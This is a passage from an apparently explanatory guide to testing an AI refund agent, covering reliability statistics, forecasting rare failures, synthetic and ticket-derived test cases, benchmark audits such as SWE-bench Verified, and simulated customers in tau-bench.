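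Their testers avoided repeating similar inputs, so the program failed about twice as often in testing as it would in use, and the method corrected for this. The shop's staff hope their suite is also harder than ordinary use, but they don't know by how much, so they can't make the same correction.

Even with a perfect profile, very low failure rates are impractical to confirm by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs. By this formula, an agent that fails one refund in a thousand has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 refunds. The paper considers flight software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testing one copy until its first failure would take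 about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They also examined models like Musa's that extrapolate from the faults already repaired. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight target, and finding the fault for the last repair would take about 340,000 years.

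*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference. If an observer has no earlier evidence about a program, a period of operation without failure gives only even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. Similarly, if every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, fifty passes give about even odds that the next fifty cases will all pass, and about a 5% chance that the next thousand will.

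A refund agent doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, and the shop can test it much faster than customers arrive, perhaps running 2,995 simulated conversations overnight. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but said that doubts about the test equipment and how it judges right answers then matter more. For the shop, these are the simulated environment and the grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, 2,995 clean passes show a failure rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, attributed to them by others, that one numerical limit applies to all software.

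### What prior evidence and design can add

The shop may have reasons to trust its agent besides the fifty tests. The same model may already handle refunds well elsewhere, or the developer may have built several reliable agents before. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the test results, but most of the confidence has to come from the prior evidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, fifty passes give a 40% probability that the agent fails on less than 1% of requests. With a standard type of prior, the owner would need to be about 92% sure that the failure rate is below 1% before the test to be 95% sure after fifty passes.

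Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, an observer could give it even odds of surviving another million hours only by having believed nearly the same thing before the test. They accept that evidence about a system's development adds to confidence, but argue that it usually adds little. A developer's earlier agents may differ from the new one in ways that matter, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

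Design arguments are more useful when the design takes a decision away from the model. The shop's refund tool can refuse any payment above the item's price, any second refund for the same item, and any refund to a card that didn't pay for the order. Those rules fit in a short program that people can read and test at every boundary. They also apply to requests that nobody foresaw, so they limit the cost of the untested kinds even though f₀ is unknown. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety functions this way, in simple subsystems that are as separate as possible.

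The tool's rules don't stop the agent from wrongly refusing Dana or inventing a delivery date. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to state exactly what they claim, because no system is dependable in every respect. The shop can support the claim that the agent cannot pay more than the customer spent largely by reading code, provided that the prices in its database are right, but it has to rely much more on tests to support the claim that the agent treats customers correctly.

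Adding a second model to check each refund is harder to justify by arithmetic. If the agent gets one refund in a hundred wrong and the checker misses one error in a hundred, multiplying the rates to get one bad refund in ten thousand is valid only if the checker is no more likely to miss the agent's errors than other errors. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and an ambiguous refund request may well mislead both models.

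### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets one harmless answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1%.

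The method converts each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The forecast for the worst query among 90,000 is the score at which the predicted share is 1/90,000.

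Most of the experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested in the main experiment, 72% of forecasts came that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The forecasts are useful as a warning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast is 0.1%, the true probability could be 0.01% or 1%.

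Applying the method to the refund agent would take a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a particular answer from a single pass through the model. Whether an agent pays the wrong person depends on several tool results and customer replies, so the shop would have to estimate each probability by running the case many times. A thousand cases with a hundred trials each would take 100,000 conversations. Repeated trials add little to an estimate of the average failure rate, but they are essential here because they show which cases sometimes go wrong. In a smaller experiment that did sample answers repeatedly, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

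The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the two differ, and suggest taking test queries from past use or a small beta test. The assumption held in their chemical and biological experiments because a language model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same prompt, and the researchers then split them into a test set and a simulated deployment. The shop could have a model write thousands of refund requests in the same way, but the resulting forecast would apply to real customers only as far as their requests resemble the model's.

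## Test cases written by a language model

A language model can turn the shop's eight cases into several hundred in an afternoon. Synthetic test cases, which come from a model or a program instead of real use, still need correct answers. They should also resemble what customers will write, but nobody at the shop can check that yet.

### Combining customers, requests and complications

A model told only to write some test requests tends to return generic, repetitive ones, as Husain and Shankar warn on hamel.dev. Recent models still have this problem. When Keren, Calderon and colleagues (*A Matter of TASTE*, 2026) asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of tool calls that an airline's agent might make, only 56 were distinct.

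Husain and Shankar advise choosing the dimensions first, meaning the ways in which requests vary. For the refund agent, these could be:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Customer | The buyer; someone who got the item as a gift; a relative writing for the buyer |
| Request | Refund for the whole order; for one item; for a second fault in an order with an earlier refund; for damage the item caused |
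| Complication | None; no order number; wants the money on another card; has already sent the item back; 31 days since delivery; parcel still in transit |

A tuple takes one value from each row. The staff write about 20 tuples by hand, choosing combinations they suspect the agent will get wrong, and a model then adds more. In a separate prompt, the model turns each tuple into a customer's message, because doing both steps at once leads to repetitive phrasing. For the relative who wants a refund for one item and has already sent it back, the model might write "my mum's kettle leaks so i posted it back monday, when does she get her money".

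Alternatively, a program can list all 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 combinations, and a model or a person can delete the impossible ones. Six are impossible here, because a parcel in transit can't have ruined a carpet and its order can't have been refunded yet. A full list guarantees that rare combinations appear. A model that proposes combinations directly produces more plausible ones but tends to miss the rare ones. Husain and Shankar recommend the full list when most combinations make sense, as they do here.

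The shop now has 66 requests, but each case also needs a starting database and a success criterion. A program can set up the records from the tuple, for example with a delivery date 31 days ago, and apply the refund policy to work out the correct result. A model could write the expected behaviour instead, but it may get the policy wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found five recurring faults in generated airline tasks: invented steps, missing questions to the customer, missing confirmations, wrong compensation and forbidden actions. In one task the customer only wants to cancel a flight, but the expected behaviour starts with changing the booking and asking for a payment method, so an agent that followed the policy could fail.

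The proportions in the suite come from the table. Customers who have already sent the item back make up 12 of the 66 cases because the table lists six complications, but real customers may do this far more or less often. For this reason, Husain and Shankar say that synthetic data can't show how common a failure is. They also distrust it for specialised documents, for languages and dialects with little written material, and for user groups that models tend to misrepresent. Rewording the same tuple five times doesn't create five new cases, for much the same reason that repeating a trial doesn't.

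### Composing tasks by program

τ²-bench (Barres et al., 2025) uses a program to build its telecom tasks from smaller blocks. Each block is one problem with a phone and has three kinds of function. An initialization function creates the problem, for example by switching on airplane mode. A solution function is a tool call that fixes it, and an assertion function checks the result, such as whether the phone has service again. Blocks that exclude each other go into the same group, and the program builds a task by taking at most one block from each group. With 15 groups, this produced 2,285 tasks. The researchers kept 114, balanced by type of problem and number of blocks.

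The program also checks every task, without relying on a model to judge the right answer. It creates the problems, applies the solutions, and confirms that the task remains unsolved until the last solution has run and that all the assertions hold at the end.

Refund cases are harder to combine than phone faults because refund rules can conflict. If airplane mode is on and mobile data is off, the agent fixes both. But suppose Dana's lamp fails 31 days after delivery, and she has already had a refund for the kettle in the same order. Under the owner's rules, a late request gets a refusal and a second fault goes to a human. A program can't compute the correct result until the owner says which rule comes first, which is useful to find out before launch. For τ²-bench, the tasks and solutions came first, and a model wrote the telecom policy from them.

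Recombining the same blocks also stops being informative after a while. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks in 2025, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Testing such a model on the other 2,171 tasks would probably reveal little more, because they combine the same faults.

Some newer methods produce the solution first and the request last. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 80.8% of the traces generated this way were valid, compared with 15% for a pipeline that generated them directly. Each accepted trace cost 5 cents instead of 12. *TaskCraft* (2026) starts with simple tasks and extends them, checking each extension before adding another.

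Keren and colleagues start from sequences of tool calls, because people who write scenarios first tend to use the same few combinations of tools. They train a simple statistical model, which predicts each tool from the previous two, to produce sequences that a language model rates as plausible. After training, about 87% of its sequences were rated plausible, compared with 7% of random sequences. They group 2,000 generated sequences by similarity and pick one representative from each group. A language model then generates a customer, a request and database records to fit each one. A further rewrite makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative and adds decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. This last stage of generating, checking and rewriting cost about $2.50 per task.

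Keren and colleagues check that a task is solvable by having an agent attempt it with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details missing. They tested this verifier on τ²-bench tasks that other researchers had already audited. Of the retail tasks it accepted, 97% were sound. But only nine of the 86 retail tasks were faulty, and the published rates imply that the verifier accepted two of those nine. If half of a generated suite were faulty, the same error rates would mean that about one in five accepted tasks was faulty.

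Tool sequences are less useful for the refund agent, which has only four tools. A refund on day 30 and a refund on day 7 use the same calls in the same order, although the day-30 refund tests the boundary of a rule. The shop's cases differ mostly in their facts and wording, so the table of dimensions probably suits this agent better.

### Comparisons with human-written tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests that people had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can count, compare and calculate from a passage. Both include small edits to a passage or question that target one skill. For example, a passage may say that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car. An edited version says the fire destroyed the guitar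 too, which changes the answer to whether he could play it afterwards.

The instructions for human writers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers developed new ones. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each a separate call to the model. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions to be valid under the original guidelines. In an earlier check, all 16 questions from the DROP prompt had been valid. By the formula for clean runs, 16 passes can't rule out a fault rate of 17%, so the shop should read more than a handful of generated cases before trusting the rest.

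Sixteen researchers in language processing then compared generated items with human-written ones, shown in random order, and often preferred the generated edits. For CondaQA paraphrases, they chose the model's version 32% of the time and the human one 19% of the time, and called the rest ties. They narrowly preferred the model's version, by 39% to 35%, for edits that changed what a negation applied to. For DROP edits that added a step of reasoning, they preferred the human version by 34% to 19%. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more strictly.

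The generated versions were also easier. The researchers tested five models on both versions, using only generated items that one researcher had judged valid and for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 72% on the human-written CondaQA questions and 83% on the generated ones. On DROP, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, its scores were 74 and 91. Llama-3.3-70B was the main exception and did worse on several of the generated CondaQA measures.

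The ranking also changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones. On the DROP questions, all five models kept their order. The samples were small, so some of the change on CondaQA may be chance. Experts who reviewed the generated items found them at least as good as the originals in most categories, but their review did not reveal that the generated items were easier.

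GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a reading test involves no tools or database. Keren and colleagues used stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, to write agent tasks for the three domains of τ²-bench. The new tasks were harder than the originals, which were written by humans or composed by a program. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash passed 82% of the original airline tasks and 56% of the new ones. In telecom, its pass rate fell from 94% to 61%.

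Much of the extra difficulty comes from the final round of rewriting. In airline and retail, success rates were 36–55% lower after Gemini 3 rewrote the tasks and 16–37% lower after GPT-5.2 did. The difficulty of a generated suite therefore depends on the prompt and the model used to generate it. If the shop asks for awkward customers, the model will write them, but the agent's score won't show how awkward real customers are.

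Whether the ranking changed depended on which model played the customer. When Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, the Gemini 3 Flash agent tied for first with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original airline tasks but came fourth of six on the new ones. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, the Gemini agent led on both. The shop should be cautious about choosing between two agents using a single generated suite.

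### A comparison with real search queries

Neither experiment compared generated requests with real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) makes that comparison for the Danish National Encyclopedia, which answers questions by searching about 240,000 articles. This is a search system and not an agent, but it has real users. Hussain and Nielbo had GPT-5.2 write questions from the articles and compared them with 1,000 queries from the logs.

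The real queries had a median length of five or six words and often just named a topic, such as "human anatomy". The generated ones averaged 10 to 20 words and used a richer vocabulary. Before searching, the system can have a language model expand the query or draft a hypothetical answer to search with, which finds more articles but takes longer. Hussain and Nielbo report that the generated queries made this step seem necessary in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of the real queries needed it.

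These two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The researchers also rewrote the generated questions as short keyword phrases, and judging by their numbers, plain search found articles for about 60% of those. A fairer comparison is how much the expensive step raised the share of queries with a result, which was 33 percentage points for the keyword phrases and 14 points for the real queries. The gain for the generated queries was still more than double, even after a model had shortened them. If the staff tell a model to write like a hurried customer, they will get shorter messages, but these may still differ from what customers send.

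### SynAE's measures of validity, fidelity and diversity

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, propose a set of measures for comparing synthetic test data with real data, specifically for agents that call tools. Their main ones are:

| Property | Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Validity rate | Share of the reference tool calls and final answers that accomplish the request |
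| Fidelity | Attribute match | Distance between the two datasets in features such as message length, number of turns and topic |
| Fidelity | Nearest-neighbour precision and recall | Share of synthetic cases that lie close to a real one, and share of real cases that lie close to a synthetic one |
| Fidelity | Tool-usage match | Distance between the datasets in how often they use each tool |
| Fidelity | Task difficulty difference | Average gap between agents' success rates on the two datasets |
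| Fidelity | Ranking divergence | Rank correlation between the agents' orders on the two datasets, where 1 means the same order |
| Diversity | Vendi score | Effective number of different cases |
| Diversity | Attribute diversity | How evenly the cases spread over chosen categories |

Tool-usage match is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each tool's share of calls in real use and its share in the synthetic cases. Suppose 35% of the refund agent's calls in real use find a customer, 40% read an order, 20% issue a refund and 5% transfer to a human, and in the synthetic cases the shares are 30%, 35%, 20% and 15%. The differences add up to 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.10. Despite the name, a lower value means a better match.

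In one experiment, three small agents passed 100%, 64% and 96% of the real tasks. On one synthetic dataset they passed 100%, 56% and 64%, an average gap of 13 points, and their ranking did not change. The same model generated another dataset with more randomness in its choice of words, and on that one the agents passed 100%, 32% and 30%. The average gap grew to 33 points, and the two weaker agents swapped places, which reduced the rank correlation to 0.5. With only three agents, a single swap between neighbours always causes a drop this large, so rank correlation is a coarse measure unless a team can test many agents.

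The Vendi score measures how many different cases a set of m cases effectively contains. It is calculated from a table of similarities between every pair of cases. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table after division by m, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), which equals 1 if all the cases are identical and m if they have nothing in common. The requests and replies in a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions scored about 10. When the researchers blanked out about 90% of the words and had a model fill the gaps, the score rose to 25, but few of the results still resembled the originals. A high score can therefore mean that the generator is producing cases that are off the subject.

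In a case study, Wang and colleagues deliberately unbalanced the same dataset by removing 90% of the conversations about certain kinds of attraction. This lowered its overall diversity score, an average of several measures, from 0.72 to 0.48. Replacing keywords, so that a request for art attractions became one for sporting attractions, raised diversity to 0.65 but reduced validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because a customer could now ask for sport and get a reply about museums or concerts. The shop would have the same problem if it replaced "kettle" with "lamp" in Dana's messages, since they would then describe a leaking lamp.

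The researchers then had models write new conversations, using a data-generation tool from NVIDIA. Validity stayed at 0.98 or above, but fidelity was 0.71 with a small Llama model, 0.79 with NVIDIA's Nemotron and 0.94 with GPT-4o-mini. Without a real dataset for comparison, the team could have seen that all three sets of conversations were valid and fairly varied, but not that GPT-4o-mini's resembled the originals much more closely.

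The shop is in that position, because every fidelity measure requires real data and it has none. All the "real" datasets in these experiments were also benchmarks, so the score of 0.94 measures how closely GPT-4o-mini imitated another test, and it is weaker evidence about customers than it seems. The unbalanced dataset scored 1.0 for fidelity, so it was apparently the standard of comparison, and a generator that fully repaired its gaps would have lost points. The shop could run into the same problem if it measured fidelity against its first few dozen customers.

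### What the shop can check without traces

The shop can check validity and diversity without real data. As with the hand-written cases, it can run each reference solution through the grader. It can also leave out a step and confirm that the grader rejects the result. A model can do the checks that involve judgment, with some human supervision. Wang and colleagues used a small model as a judge, and it agreed with people fairly well on 100 synthetic conversations (Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

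*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* proposes using a language model to score each task from 1 to 10 on how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request, and separately on how well it fits the policy. When the researchers swapped the expected behaviour between tasks, the score for fitting the request fell steadily as the share of swapped tasks rose from 20% to 80%. A low score is a reason to read a task, but not proof of a fault. The human-written airline tasks in τ³-bench scored about as low as tasks from the weakest generators, probably because the human-written tasks give only the correct outcome and not the steps. The shop's own success criteria are often equally brief.

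The same framework measures policy coverage as the share of rules that customers try to break in at least three tasks. The τ³-bench airline tasks covered 31% or 46% of the rules, depending on the judge. The shop's eight hand-written cases include one late request and one second fault, but no request for a refund on a parcel in transit. The 66 generated cases include six such requests, so the larger suite covers this part of the policy better.

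Realism is harder to check. *PQR* (2026), a method for generating realistic questions that a question-answering agent gets wrong, averages realism ratings from three models by different developers. Those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's, which is good enough to pick out stilted messages for rewriting. But both the people and the models rated how realistic a question seemed, and a request can seem natural even if no customer ever sends it.

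These checks compare the suite with the policy, the tools or someone's assumptions about customers, so none would reveal a kind of request that the staff had left out of their table.

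## Tasks taken from work people already do

Support tickets, bug reports and finished commissions contain real requests, so a team can build test cases from them instead of inventing requests. Suppose a new shop has no such records, but its owner has also run an older shop for years, where two employees answer refund emails. Their closed tickets show people doing the job that the new shop's agent will take over.

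### Turning a support ticket into a test case

In an invented ticket from 3 June, Marek writes "hi again, toaster keeps tripping the fuse box. refund pls, incl the delivery". An employee asks for the order number, Marek sends it, and the employee refunds €38 for the toaster and €5 for delivery.

The opening request is Marek's first message, copied as he typed it. He gave the order number only when asked, so it goes with the facts the simulated customer withholds until asked. "Hi again" refers to a phone call nobody wrote down. If something said on the phone decided the refund, the staff have to add it to the case or drop the ticket.

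The staff also need to rebuild the order database as it stood when Marek wrote. Today's record shows the order as refunded, so an agent that saw it would rightly refuse to pay again. They restore the old status, remove the refund and any later orders, and set the test's date to 3 June so that the toaster is still within its 30 days.

Next, they hide the resolution. The employee's replies, the internal notes and tags such as "faulty, refunded" would all give away the answer.

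The employee's decision can help define the success criterion but can't be the criterion itself, because the employee refunded the delivery charge as a kindness. The new shop's policy doesn't mention delivery charges, so that part of the request should go to a human, and a refund tool that caps payments at the item's price would reject €43 anyway. The agent should therefore refund €38 to the original card and transfer the delivery question. If the owner would also be satisfied with an agent that transferred the whole request and refunded nothing, the grader has to accept that end state too.

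Finally, the staff replace Marek's name, email address, postcode and card digits. The replacements must match in the messages and the database, or the identity check will fail. The best published model for this step is *Remote Labor Index*, in which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) replaced the names and logos of freelancers' clients with invented ones but kept the clients' phrasing wherever they could. Some tickets identify a customer through the events they describe, such as a cancelled wedding, and the shop may have to leave those out.

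### Bug reports and SWE-bench

Software projects keep unusually complete records. A user reports a bug as an "issue", and a developer answers with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code and often includes tests. For *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 open-source projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and required at least one to go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

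SWE-bench gives the model a GitHub issue and the code as it was before the issue was fixed. The model succeeds if its own fix passes the tests added with the original fix without breaking the old ones. In 2023 the best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

OpenAI later paid engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks and in 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting results on them in February 2026, when the top score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imports a function, `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked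 for behavior that the task description didn't include. For example, one developer had fixed three issues in a single pull request, and the task described only one of them.

It's easy to make the same mistake with tickets. If the employee also corrected Marek's address while the order was open, a grader that checks for a match with the final database from the old shop will fail an agent that did everything Marek asked.

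OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fix for certain tasks, and Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This probably inflates current scores. The audit's figures imply at least 82 faulty tasks among the 500. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 93.9%, or about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the tasks that OpenAI considered faulty. It may have passed some by inferring hidden requirements from each project's conventions, but memorization is a likely explanation for others. The older shop's tickets have never been public, which is an advantage over GitHub issues.

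OpenAI first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description specified a single space, but its hidden test required two. Other tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

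OpenAI attributes the faults to the tasks' origin. Developers wrote the issues and tests for one another, often during long discussions, and the tests only had to check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That should make the grading fairer, but it gives up some of the appeal of the original issues, which people wrote to get a bug fixed, not to test a model. The industry is already moving away from SWE-bench, and the coding results in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest model, no longer include it.

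### Professionals' own work and GDPval

Most jobs don't produce automatic tests. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write tasks based on their past work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. Human reviewers checked each task about five times.

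Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human's work with a model's, without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. More recent results often use other scales. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranks them against each other on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led that ranking in June 2026 with 1,890 points. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports the share of points earned on a checklist. Neither scale measures how often a current model matches a professional.

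A win rate also gives every loss the same weight. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, and the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that included insulting a customer and recommending fraud. An online shop would want to count those failures separately.

The requests are also more complete than many real ones, because the people who wrote them knew that the reader would have no other information. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse.

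### Paid commissions and the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues built 240 test cases, mostly from work that freelancers had already sold. They bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, filtered them, and added about 40 from elsewhere. The projects include floor plans, product animations and browser games. Each has a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

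The researchers used human judges because automated systems could not yet assess work this complex. The judges compared the two versions as a whole, because work could satisfy a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later attempt to replace the human judges with a model. The automated judge matched people's overall acceptance rate on older agents, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted only 6.3%. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order. If the shop calibrates a model grader on one version of its agent, it should check the grader against people again when it changes the agent's model.

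In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, helped by better software that included a second agent to criticise the work. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% applies only to the kinds of freelance work that Mazeika and colleagues tested, not to freelance work as a whole. They left out most writing jobs because models could already do many of them, which lowers the score. They also left out teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, which probably raises it. They excluded customer service too, so the result is almost no evidence about handling refunds.

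A team's own records are more relevant to its decision, even if there are fewer of them. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Which work survives the filters

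Each step in turning a job into test cases leaves out some of the work. Some is missing before anyone starts choosing tasks, because the records are incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a set of real coding tasks that developers listed from their own projects. About half had no formal issue in the project's records, so a method like SWE-bench's would have missed them. The older shop's tickets likewise omit most phone calls and every customer who gave up without writing.

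These datasets also leave out unfinished work. SWE-bench keeps only fixes that a project accepted, and the Remote Labor Index keeps only projects that the freelancer completed. If a customer stopped replying to a support ticket, the ticket has no outcome on which to base a success criterion, but the agent will meet such customers too.

The remaining cases must also make sense on their own. GDPval excludes work that depends on personal data, communication between people, or a lot of unwritten knowledge. At the shop, this filter removes tickets that an employee could settle only by remembering the customer. METR scores its own tasks on sixteen signs of messiness found in real work. The average score is 3.2 out of 16, and no task scores above 8.

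Someone must also be able to grade the result. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out search-engine marketing because its results take time to appear. The shop would have to leave out many disputes because two employees might reasonably have decided them differently.

These losses matter because they aren't spread evenly. If a kind of request makes up a share wᵢ of all tickets and a share sᵢ of those tickets survives, it makes up wᵢsᵢ / Σwⱼsⱼ of the suite. With invented figures:

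| Kind of ticket | Share of all tickets | Share that survives | Share of suite | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 70% | 60% | 82% | 1% |
| Part of an order | 20% | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| Dispute | 10% | 10% | 2% | 40% |

The agent would fail 5.7% of all the tickets but only 2.4% of the suite. The shop can partly correct this because it can count how many tickets of each kind it started with, which a team that invents its cases can't do. It gives each case a weight of 1/sᵢ, so one surviving dispute counts as much as six whole-order refunds, and the weighted failure rate returns to 5.7%. But this correction assumes that the surviving disputes are as hard as the discarded ones, and they are probably easier, since people could agree on the answers. Weighting also can't restore a kind of ticket that the filters removed completely.

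Selection can also make a suite harder. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a spreadsheet test, professionals each started from a workflow in which leading models had already failed them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the pass rate will understate how well a model handles ordinary spreadsheets.

### Coverage, proportions and wording

An archive of tickets improves coverage more than further brainstorming would. It may well include the man who wants a refund for his mother's order and the customer who has already posted the kettle back. Coverage is easier when the job is narrow, because the shop can draw hundreds of cases from a single kind of work. GDPval's public tasks, by contrast, cover 208 of the 1,470 job tasks on the official US list it used, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that five public cases are too few to cover an occupation. But the tickets can't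 include behaviour that the agent itself provokes, such as customers trying to trick it into paying or typing "human" until somebody answers.

To estimate the proportion of each kind of request, the staff should count requests in the whole archive, before any filtering, over a full year so that the January returns are included. Musa and Ackerman had this sort of existing system in mind for an operational profile. How well the profile transfers depends on how similar the two shops' goods and customers are. An agent that replies within seconds at midnight may also attract small requests that nobody would have bothered to email.

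Real customers wrote these messages, but they wrote them for an employee to read later, and people write differently depending on who or what will answer. The issues in SWE-bench average 195 words, while readers of the Danish encyclopedia typed five or six words into its search box. Messages to a refund agent in a chat window may resemble neither, and checking would require records of people using the agent.

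Marek's later messages are harder to reuse than his first because they answer an employee's questions. The agent may ask different ones, so a person or a program still has to reply to it as Marek.

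## Simulated customers compared with real people in τ-bench

Most teams have a language model play the customer. A simulated customer costs a few cents per conversation and is available at any hour, but its behavior affects the test results. τ-bench is useful for studying this effect because two research groups have replaced its simulated customers with people and compared the results.

### How a τ-bench task works

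Yao and colleagues wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders, all invented. The agent has a policy and a set of tools. The simulated customer has an instruction, hidden from the agent, that gives it an identity, a goal and some preferences. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation with a stop signal. As in Dana's case, a program then compares the final database with the correct one. In some tasks the program also checks the agent's messages for required facts, such as the amount of a refund, and the agent has to pass both checks.

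This works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the instruction has to settle every choice the customer might face. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran it with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent, read the conversation and reworded anything ambiguous. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked the ones the agent rarely or never passed. Even so, four of the 40 GPT-4o retail failures they examined came from a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction.

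### One conversation from the customer's side

The agent was at fault in the failed keyboard and thermostat exchange described earlier, but the simulated customer also affected the outcome. The simulator had to play Yusuf Rossi, ZIP code 19122, who wanted to exchange both items from one order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop had no clicky, full-size keyboard with a coloured backlight, he would take one without a backlight. He also wanted everything settled "in one go".

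The customer opened by giving his order number and asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asked for his email address. The simulator's instruction didn't contain one, so the customer said he wasn't comfortable sharing it in chat and offered his name and ZIP code. The agent found his account and asked which items he wanted to exchange and what he wanted instead.

He described only the keyboard. The agent offered two clicky full-size models, one with a white backlight and one without. He chose the one without and confirmed the exchange, which the agent carried out. He mentioned the thermostat only when the agent asked if he needed anything else. By then the tool no longer allowed a second exchange, so the agent passed him to a human and the trial scored 0.

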